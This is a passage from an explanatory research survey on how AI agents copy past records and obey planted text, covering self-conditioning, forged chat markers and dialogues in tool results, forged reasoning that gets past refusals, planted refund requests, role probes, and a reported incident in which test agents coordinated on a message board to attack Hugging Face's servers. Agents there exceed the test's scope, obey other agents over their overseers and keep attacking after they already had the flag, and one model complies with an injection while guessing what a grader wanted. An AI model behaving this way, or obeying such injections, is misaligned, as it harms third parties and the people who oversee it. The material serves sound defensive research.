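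The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation doesn't prove copying, since similar questions often have similar right answers. They have better evidence from the driving agent. They retrieved the same old tasks and changed only the stored answers, replacing the agent's own with correct ones, and the agent performed better from the start.

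They then compared four rules for what to store. The figures are percentages of tasks the agents did correctly.

| What the memory keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every new attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

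Storing all past work in memory hurt two agents and made almost no difference to the third. The agents' mistakes went into memory, came back as examples and led to more mistakes. But when the memory kept only correct work, following past cases more than doubled the health agent's accuracy. Stopping agents from following past cases would lose that benefit, so it is better to control which cases they see.

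Deleting records later can help for the same reason. When Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results, as judged against known answers, the health agent's score rose from 38.9% to 42.7% with about a fifth fewer records. When a language model judged the results instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A shop cleaning up its old tickets needs a reliable way to tell good decisions from bad ones, and can't rely on the old assistant's confident tone to do this.

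In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the agent copied its own past work, which the program presented as an example to follow. A ticket export that an employee asks the agent to summarise is neither the agent's own work nor presented as an example. But if the shop adds a tool that fetches "similar past cases" whenever a complaint arrives, the agent will be working in nearly the same conditions as in the experiments, except that the past decisions will be another company's instead of its own.

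*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In propagation, a stored error affects what the agent does later. In reproduction, the agent also draws general lessons from its experience, and the error ends up in a new lesson. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly notes that this customer doesn't need to send photographs. A later agent follows the note and refunds her without a photograph, and the new ticket then seems to justify writing the same note again. Deleting the original note wouldn't stop this, because the newer tickets already reflect it. The same loop can form between agents that read each other's posts.

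### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's own mistakes affect it. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, they named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group they tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

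Long inputs make models less accurate whatever the content, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of content from that of length. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that the model is continuing with the most likely text, which after many wrong answers is another wrong answer.

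Small losses of accuracy matter a great deal over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with an even chance of success is:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 95% accuracy, the same chance covers only about 14 steps. These figures assume constant accuracy, but under self-conditioning accuracy falls as mistakes build up.

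Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think this may be because reinforcement learning trains such models to complete tasks rather than continue text, or because the models start each turn without their earlier reasoning. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. Most current agents reason before acting, so they may be much less prone to this kind of copying than the chat models of 2024. This may not apply to everything an agent reads, because reasoning did not reliably protect models against stray instructions in the tests by Su and colleagues.

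The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning contributed to 20% to 48% of them, although they judged this by hand.

Later work has removed the model's replies instead of altering them. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models each worked through 48 tasks over several turns, with and without their own earlier replies. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without them, and in 5 only with them. Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information when its input included its earlier requests. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) also found that deleting earlier replies helped, raising accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in six models that answer questions about videos. Shorter inputs don't explain this, because hiding the replies without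 moving the rest of the text helped about as much. Wrong earlier replies also made similar later answers more likely.

Deleting history can also remove information the agent needs. *Feedback That Backfires* is about small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It cites a model fitted to coding tasks, in which errors were 7.1 times as frequent when the failed attempt was still in the context. Clearing the context would remove the bad example, but also the error message that explains what went wrong. Similarly, the shop's agent can't report the three refunds if someone has deleted them from the export.

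In all these experiments, the earlier replies were in the assistant role, as the model's own turns. When an agent retrieves an exported conversation, the old assistant's replies are in a tool result, and the agent's own history may contain no mistakes. The results apply most directly if the agent confuses those replies with its own.

### When the reply is someone else's

How much that confusion would matter depends on whether models follow their own replies more than other people's. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an extreme test in simulated societies of interacting agents. The experimenters gave each of two agents, one of them authoritarian, the other's memory and conversation history, but left its own persona prompt in place. Each then behaved like the agent whose history it had received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity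 of its wording to that agent's rose from 0.01 to 0.47 in one case and 0.22 in the other. Another agent's real history, presented as the recipient's own, outweighed the recipient's persona prompt.

A single sentence can have some of the same effect. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with an answer the model hadn't preferred, labelled as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o favoured the planted answer over its original choice in 91% of trials when the answer was labelled as its own, 44% when it was labelled as the user's and 17% when it was labelled as another AI's. The word "your" accounted for most of this effect in a smaller test, where the rate was 81% with "Note that your previous answer was" and 13% without "your".

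Three older models showed large gaps of this kind. In the other five, the gap between an answer attributed to the model itself and one attributed to another AI ranged from 5 percentage points, for GPT-5.4, to 27. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so models may change their answers to them more readily than their answers about a $50 limit.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found an even smaller preference. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself than when it credited another model. They also gave 34 versions wrong answers to correct, and all 34 corrected every answer, regardless of its stated author. Since no model failed, the test can't show whether a harder task would reveal a difference. It does show that a model can rate an answer slightly higher because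 the answer is labeled as its own and still correct it.

These two experiments changed a sentence about who had written the answer, but didn't move the answer from an assistant message to a tool result. They therefore test how a model responds to a claim about authorship, not how it responds to role labels.

A weaker preference for their own replies helps models only if they also resist other people's replies. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested whether they do, using questions that the models answered correctly by themselves. Each model received the question with another party's wrong draft, and the experimenters varied only how they introduced the draft. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

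| Model | No draft | From a teammate | From an unverified tool | No source given | Teammate, with a note that evidence comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

Each figure comes from only 64 or 70 questions, so the differences between the labels are too small to mean much. The draft clearly affected the first two models, and calling its source unverified barely helped. This experiment is among the closest here to a chat export, because the models were reading someone else's finished reply. However, the draft answered the same question the model had to answer, while the shop's old approvals answer earlier complaints, so the agent has more reason to disregard them.

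A model may also defer to a source that it correctly identifies as someone else. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that is associated with deferring to a named source. Removing this direction from four families of models reduced how often they followed wrong sources in retrieved documents by 22.5 to 31.2 percentage points. Removing the directions associated with the user or the assistant had smaller effects. Better labelling might therefore stop the shop's agent from writing "as I did last time" without making it defer less to the old assistant.

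The content of a claim can matter more than its source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims changed models' answers even when the prompt attributed them to someone other than the user. The experimenters also compared the influence of an answer from a lookup tool the model had called with that of a user's report that the tool had given the same answer. For most models, the report had nearly as much influence. If the old assistant wrote "I've checked, and your refund is approved", the shop's agent may trust that sentence almost as much as a check it made itself.

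## Forged conversations and how models judge who is speaking

The assistant in the shop's ticket export really did write its replies, but an attacker can also invent both sides of a conversation and leave it where an agent will read it. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes an early version of this attack, in which an invented exchange leads a model to abandon the user's task for the attacker's. The attacker can tailor the exchange to the user's question, use a general-purpose one, or do without a template. According to the paper, the attack is possible because a model can't verify that text came from the role named as its source.

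The chat template's markers should make up for that, because providers generally neutralise copies of them in tool results and a model could in principle rely only on the real ones. Researchers first tested how far models do this by forging the markers and observing how agents responded. More recent tests measure what happens inside the models.

### Invented dialogues in tool results

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) attacked agents running on nine models, six of them open with public chat templates and three closed (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They placed the attacks in the tool results of AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant instructions in what simulated agents read. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the planted instruction.

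The planted text came in four types. It contained either a single command, preceded by a line telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions, or a seven-turn dialogue in which a user gradually leads up to the same command and an assistant agrees to carry it out. Each version appeared either as plain text or in a forged copy of the model's own chat template, with markers for the system, user and assistant roles.

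On AgentDojo, the single command succeeded about 5% of the time on average as plain text and about 32% of the time in forged markers. On InjecAgent, the forged markers roughly tripled its average success rate, from about 15% to 46%. These averages cover only the six open models. The dialogue in forged markers succeeded more often, averaging 39.0% on AgentDojo and 52.3% on InjecAgent. Agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B completed 81% of them without an attack and 28% when the tool results contained a command in forged markers.

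Of the four types, the plain-text dialogue most resembles an ordinary chat export because it names its speakers in plain words and arrives inside a tool result. The table compares its success rate (%) with that of the plain-text command.

| Model | AgentDojo, command | AgentDojo, dialogue | InjecAgent, command | InjecAgent, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 60.9 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
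| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 1.8 | 50.1 | 16.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Average | 5.2 | 20.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

On AgentDojo, the forged dialogue worked better than the command on all six models, though by less than a point on Llama 4. On InjecAgent, it did about as well as the command on four models and far worse on the other two, so its average was half the command's. It's hard to say why the results differ between the two benchmarks.

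When the forged dialogue worked, it often didn't need forged markers. On AgentDojo, a plain dialogue succeeded more often than a command in forged markers against Qwen3 and Grok-2, and adding markers to the dialogue raised its success rate by less than two points against Grok-2 and Kimi K2. Two off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the same dialogues more often when they had no markers, so the detectors seem to react mainly to the markers.

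However, the command and the dialogue compared in the table differ in more than form. The command begins with an instruction to drop everything else, while the dialogue presents the request as an extra one that the user has authorised and gives reasons for it. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues to be persuasive, and Chang and colleagues checked each by hand for coherence and missing parts of the command. A customer's stray line about a new card has not been prepared in this way, so the table is a poor guide to how often an agent would obey a real ticket.

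Chang and colleagues found that adding turns didn't help the attacker either. Success stayed roughly level, although agents completed fewer of their users' tasks. In the many-shot attacks of the previous section, success kept rising with the number of exchanges. The two kinds of invented conversation probably work differently, with the model copying a pattern from hundreds of compliant replies but being persuaded by the content of a seven-turn dialogue.

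### Near-copies of a marker also work

An attacker who doesn't know the model's template can use another model's. Chang and colleagues wrapped the same command in different models' templates and found that the closer the template was to the target's own, the more often the attack succeeded. They measured closeness by comparing how a model internally represents the two sets of markers. Against Qwen3 on AgentDojo, attacks using Kimi K2's similar template succeeded 47.0% of the time, while those using Grok-2's dissimilar one succeeded 19.2% of the time, barely above plain text. GPT-4o's template is secret, but using the template of gpt-oss, an open model from the same company, raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%.

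The attack stayed stronger than plain text on all three models that Chang and colleagues tried, even when they randomly deleted, replaced or inserted characters in up to a tenth of the marker text. Swapping the letters for lookalikes from other alphabets reduced its success to about the level of plain text. The model represents the lookalikes quite differently from the original letters, although a person would find them a better copy than the damaged markers.

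Neutralising real markers in tool results therefore gives an agent only limited protection. It keeps the exact token that opens a user's turn out of the results, but a similar string may be enough to make the model treat the text as the user's.

Chang and colleagues also compared how much of a model's attention went to the user's instruction and to the attacker's. Adding forged markers raised the attacker's share from 47% to 54% in Qwen3 and from 49% to 68% in gpt-oss. All the models in this work date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

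### Small requests and false refunds

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment firm, tested more recent models and posted the results on LessWrong in 2026. In three days he made just over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In his basic test, a user asks about the weather in Boston, and a tool returns the weather followed by a planted instruction to reply with a meaningless code.

Claude Opus 5 ignored the planted line in all six attempts and complied in all six when the same line came as a real user message, as a model that respects roles should. Fisher then put the line back in the tool result, surrounded by forged markers that seemed to end the result and begin a user's turn. Opus complied in two of six attempts when the markers were generic and in five of six when they imitated those of Llama 3, a rival company's model. With so few attempts, the increase from zero to two could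 easily be chance, but an increase from zero to five is hard to explain that way.

He got a larger effect by changing the size of the planted request. When the request was to include the code somewhere in the answer, 88.5% of 96 attempts succeeded. When it was to give the code instead of an answer, the rate was 34.4% in calm wording and 38.5% in urgent capitals, so tone made little difference. Models complied much more often with requests to do something extra than with requests to abandon the user's question. This may also explain some of the success of the dialogues in *ChatInject*, where the planted request was an addition to the user's task.

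A model has little reason to refuse to include a meaningless code, though, because it harms nobody. Fisher's refund test is more serious and closely resembles the shop's case. A support agent had a tool for issuing refunds and a system message that allowed them only when the ticket justified it. The ticket contained a planted request for a $500 refund without confirmation. Across 144 attempts, sixteen models made 34 of these refunds, and twelve of the models made at least one.

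| Wording of the planted request | Refunds issued |
|---|---|
| Polite aside | 1 of 48 |
| Calm note presented as coming from the system | 24 of 48 |
| Order to override the refund policy | 9 of 48 |

Fisher thinks the override did worse than the note because it announced that it was breaking the policy. That seems partly right, but the polite aside made no such announcement and almost never worked. Only the note claimed to come from the system, which may explain part of its success. The customer's line about her new card is closer to the polite aside, which is mildly reassuring. It is less reassuring that the line asks for something easy to do while handling her complaint.

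Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90 trials, while a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion resisted every attempt. Within Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, however, the failure rate fell from 94% for the smallest model to 34% for the largest. Fisher's explanation, which is a guess, is that companies work harder on their best models.

Fisher produced these results alone in three days, and many of the figures for single models are based on six or nine attempts. He found four errors in his own scoring and design, each of which had changed an important number. He had saved every reply, so he could score them again, and he has published the data. The large pooled differences are probably real, but the ranking of individual models is much less certain.

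Some of the failures may also be attempts to pass a test, because an obviously artificial code can lead a model to guess what the grader wants. More trials wouldn't fix this. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, identified the planted text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, but it complied in 39 and never warned the user. Its written reasoning included guesses about what the grader wanted. When Fisher pasted the same material into a terminal by hand, it guessed the other way and refused.

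Fisher also noticed that models generally looked more resistant when he pasted in a transcript by hand. He suspects they treat a pasted transcript as a document to analyse, whereas in his main tests they were inside the conversation. He didn't measure this separately. If he is right, a transcript plainly presented as an export is safer than one that blends into the agent's own history.

### How a role probe works

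A model that obeys a planted line may have mistaken it for the user's own words, or it may have recognised it as tool output and obeyed it anyway. An agent's actions look the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes to examine the model's internal activity.

They began with about 250 passages of web text and other ordinary training text, none of it written for a chat. They made five copies of each passage and put the real markers of a different role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool) around each copy. Many recent models have a separate reasoning role for the working they write before they answer.

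Next, they ran every copy through the model and recorded its hidden state at each token. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token, and it carries whatever the model has worked out about that token so far. On these numbers they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts which role's markers surrounded the text:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$$

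Here *h*ₜ is the hidden state at token *t*, *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the probe's learned weights for role *r*, and the sum runs over all roles. A token's "Userness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role, and a passage's Userness is the average over its tokens. Ye and colleagues define scores for the other roles in the same way, and call the score for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

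All the copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe can only learn how the markers change the hidden states. A probe trained on real chats would be useless for this purpose, because real user messages have user markers and also sound like users, and nobody could tell which of the two the probe had learned. Ye and colleagues also added random filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role.

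A userness score of 80% means that the hidden states closely resemble those of text inside user markers. It doesn't mean that the model would name the user as the text's source, or that it will obey the text.

### User-like text in a tool result

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% CoTness, and the user's and assistant's text scored 5% or less. They then removed every marker. A probe that had learned only the effect of markers should have detected no reasoning, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user markers, and the reasoning still scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

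The next test is the most relevant to a chat export. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations, had each of four open models write replies to them, and put each whole conversation inside tool markers. If the markers alone determined how the models judged who was speaking, Userness and Assistantness would both have dropped to nearly zero.

| Model | User's text: Userness with user markers | With tool markers | Assistant's text: Assistantness with assistant markers | With tool markers |
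|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

Both scores stayed high. The probe for the tool role should have given close to 100% but never gave more than 20%. This pattern held from the early layers of each network to the late ones, so the later layers didn't correct the error.

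The paper's explanation is that markers and writing style shift the hidden states in the same direction, and that style shifts them further. A model could plausibly learn this because the text inside user markers also reads like a user's message in nearly all of its training conversations, so going by the writing alone is almost always right. In the discussion under *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the LessWrong version of this work, Ye says he suspects that models pick up these associations before any chat training, and that they are hard to undo with later training.

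Position in the input also misleads models about system text. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens near the start scored close to 100% Systemness even without any markers, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. A genuine system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. Ye and colleagues then gave the model 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted. The balance of Systemness and Userness predicted fairly well which message the model would follow, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A prediction based on length scored 0.59.

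The assistant figures are more troubling for the shop's agent. If they also apply to this agent, it would represent the old assistant's replies much as it represents its own, even though those replies are in a tool result. But each model in this test read replies it had written itself. The replies in the shop's old tickets came from another company's assistant, which may well sound different, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would matter.

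### Forged reasoning

To see how these scores relate to behaviour, Ye and colleagues forged a model's own reasoning, the role it has most reason to trust. A model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning without checking them again. They had another model write short passages in the style of the target's reasoning, each concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and added them to the request in an ordinary user message. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time without the forgery. With it, they complied about 60% of the time on average, with rates of 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others.

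The argument in the forged passage hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The gap would probably be larger if the models were judging the passage as a stranger's claim.

The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When Ye and colleagues had a model reword each forgery in normal prose, keeping the argument but removing the clipped sentences and stock phrases typical of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the CoTness of the forged passages also fell, from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, so the original forgeries were more typical of its reasoning than the real thing. When they changed one feature at a time, smoothing out the sentence structure cut success to 26%, and replacing a single stock phrase, "The user", cut it to 42%.

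Agents were also vulnerable to forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise and hid in them a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on every other model. With forged reasoning beside it, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. Logs of other agents' work can include genuine reasoning, so an agent could encounter such text without any attacker. Nobody has shown that these logs mislead an agent by accident, but the reasoning in them has the style that made the forgeries work.

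Warning the models about forged reasoning barely helped. In the LessWrong discussion, Ye and colleagues report adding a warning to the system message and testing three of the models on another set of harmful requests. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% and from 88% to 83% for the other two. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but then failed to spot the forgery. One commenter objected that these models are too small for a fair test, since larger ones can sometimes detect changes to their history.

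Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack. They think the models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which is still a judgment about style. They also warn that a model that has learned to discount its own reasoning may act on it less reliably, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who read it to understand the model.

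### From 2% to 70%

Forged reasoning is an unusual attack. More commonly, a tool result contains a fake user command. To test this kind of attack, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 frames to go around a single command, so they could vary how user-like it seemed without changing its wording. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated other models' chat formats, and some were meaningless. The researchers hid the framed command in web pages, ran 1,000 attempts on an agent using gpt-oss-20b, and measured the Userness of the command but not the frame.

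The group of attempts with the lowest Userness succeeded 2% of the time and the group with the highest succeeded 70%, with a nearly steady rise between them. Frames that named the user as the speaker made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. So a plain-text claim about who was speaking, like those on every other line of a chat export, changed how the model represented the words that followed.

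A regression separates the effect of the claim from that of the score:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *U* is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. The *D* labeled "user" is 1 if the frame names the user as the speaker and 0 otherwise, and the *D* labeled "tool" is 1 if the frame names a tool and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 for a command framed as an assistant's message, and the formula then gives a 28% chance of success when *U* is 0.2 and 70% when it is 0.5. Userness therefore predicts success even among frames that name the same speaker.

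One of the five frames with the lowest Userness presented the command as an assistant's message. An agent reading the shop's export may therefore be less likely to obey a command in the old assistant's lines than one in the customer's. This would not stop the agent from copying the old assistant.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues call role confusion the mechanism behind prompt injection. Their experiments show that style causes attacks to succeed, because success collapsed when they changed the style but kept the argument the same. Role scores also rose and fell with success. The evidence that role confusion is the mechanism is weaker. A user-like style could raise Userness and separately make the model obey, in which case Userness would predict obedience without causing it.

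To settle this, someone would have to change the hidden states directly, without changing the text, and see whether the model still obeys. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised much the same worry about using the probes as a defence. Li and colleagues' experiment on self-recognition had the right design. They edited the hidden states, which led models to say they had written a user's message. This makes it more credible that such representations affect what a model does, but saying it wrote a message is very different from sending someone a refund.

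Gupta and Tembey (2026) provide an outside check on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They collected 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model and tested how well five internal measurements, including an adapted role probe that measured Systemness, told the two apart. Each measurement's score is the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

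| Measurement | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Shift of attention away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe trained to spot injected text | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe picked out successful attacks better than failed ones on both models, as the theory of role confusion predicts, although the gap was small on Gemma 4. The shift in attention tracked success better than the probe did on both models. The model may first misjudge the speaker and, as a result, attend to the wrong instruction, or the attention shift may be a separate cause. Gupta and Tembey don't claim to know which, and they too call for experiments that intervene on the model.

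Their set of attacks makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret. To get enough successes, they replaced some failed attacks with versions strengthened by a line that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. On Gemma 4, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had such a line. The line could raise Systemness by itself, whether or not it was the reason the attack worked.

In the last row of the table, a probe trained to spot injected text did best on attacks that failed, which points to a bigger problem for the theory. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and to reject. One failed attack on Gemma 4 was a quoted conversation in which a client pressed an assistant to list stored passwords. Gemma 4 summarised it correctly, reporting that the user had tried to trick the AI and that the AI had refused.

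Models don't always reject the injections they recognise. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work on Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which the model had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Fisher's Qwen3.5 results show the same pattern. These models seem to have identified the text as suspect, so confusion about the speaker can't be the whole reason they complied. Ye and colleagues might reply that a model can label text an injection in its output while still representing it internally as the user's command, and they say in the LessWrong discussion that a forgery can affect a model that has detected it. Nobody has measured Userness in these cases, so the reply is untested.

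Role confusion is probably a common reason why agents obey planted text. The evidence is strongest for open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the rise from 2% to 70% comes from only one of them. Role confusion isn't the only reason, so a model that always identified the speaker correctly would still sometimes follow instructions from the wrong one.

### Copying without a command

None of these experiments measured imitation, which Ye and colleagues raise as an open question under the name "subconscious steering". Suppose an agent fetches a product page with an enthusiastic tone. If the model doesn't sharply separate roles, some of that enthusiasm might leak into the agent's own persona and make it more likely to recommend the product, even if the page contains no commands. They mention early tests with mixed results. Mentioning cockroaches on food product pages didn't put agents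 off buying, but other wording did change how trusting or sceptical the agents were. Ye and colleagues also ask whether this leakage is the same thing as in-context learning.

Many-shot jailbreaks may work partly because the model represents the quoted replies as its own and continues in the same manner, as it would after its own earlier turns. Ye and colleagues found that the CoTness of a forged passage (how strongly the model represents it as its own reasoning) rises as the passage goes on, and they speculate that a similar build-up could help explain these jailbreaks. Anil and colleagues' experiment with speakers renamed "banana" and "orange" is consistent with this idea, since the model soon represented them much like a user and an assistant.

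But a model can copy text without mistaking who is speaking. It will continue a glossary that has no speakers, and it learns from sample answers that a developer has labelled as samples. Role confusion could strengthen the tendency to copy without causing it. Researchers could test this by putting the same earlier replies in different frames from the set of 212, measuring their Assistantness, and checking whether an agent copies the high-scoring ones more.

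Precedent depends even less on confusion about who is speaking, because an agent can know who approved the three refunds and still cite them. Suppose the shop rewrote its export as a plain summary, with entries such as "the previous support company's assistant approved a refund of $180". That would remove the cheerful apologies and most of the assistant's style. Judging by the style-removal test, it might well stop the agent from treating the replies as its own, but the agent could still use the three approvals as precedent.

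## Records of agents reading other agents' posts

Three records from 2026 show what agents did with posts that other agents had left for anyone to find, rather than with text a researcher had chosen for an experiment. OpenAI's agents set up a message board during a test, other agents left answers on a public wiki, and a forum called Moltbook has collected millions of posts by AI agents. Agents read all of these through tools, so under OpenAI's Model Spec the posts have no authority over them. But unlike the replies in the shop's ticket export, many of the posts came from agents that were still running and could respond.

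### A message board in a hacking test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied them all with software. Within three days, hundreds of them were attacking the real servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

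*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It draws on a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

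In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded it was in scope. These doubts rarely changed what an agent did, though one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

### Accepted assignments and inherited notes

The attack grew out of one agent's request on the board for Hugging Face login credentials. The next day, another agent took on the search and posted working ones. Other agents assigned work on a larger scale. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

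The agents obeyed these assignments, but they may have had some reason to think them legitimate, because OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the case as an example of agents failing to distrust goals that other agents pass on.

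The coordinator had itself begun by reading another agent's notes. The agent that started the board was running short of budget, so it passed its findings to the coordinator, which had the same task and far more budget left. After reading that its predecessor had already inspected a certain piece of source code, the coordinator concluded that it didn't need to check the code itself. It accepted the result on its predecessor's word, much as the shop's agent might accept the old assistant's "I've checked". Any engineer taking over a project saves time this way, and nothing in the transcript suggests that the inspection was faulty.

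The predecessor also mistakenly told the newcomer that the scorer strictly checked how agents got the flag. Agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag without using the specified flaw, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. In many cases they were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

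Some agents worried about whom to believe, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action, several began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one then acted on a signed order, apparently without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proved only which agent had written the order, not that the agent had any right to give it.

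### Copied habits and cited precedents

The board also contains a clear case of copying. As messages piled up, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first, and this time others adopted the practice. A later agent looked at a mailbox, noted in its reasoning that it would use the new convention because the listing would be shorter, and made its own.

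This agent copied deliberately and for a good reason, unlike an agent that picks up a cheerful apology without noticing. The two separate inventions show that agents can also end up behaving alike without copying. A researcher who saw only the finished mailboxes couldn't have told the second inventor from the imitator.

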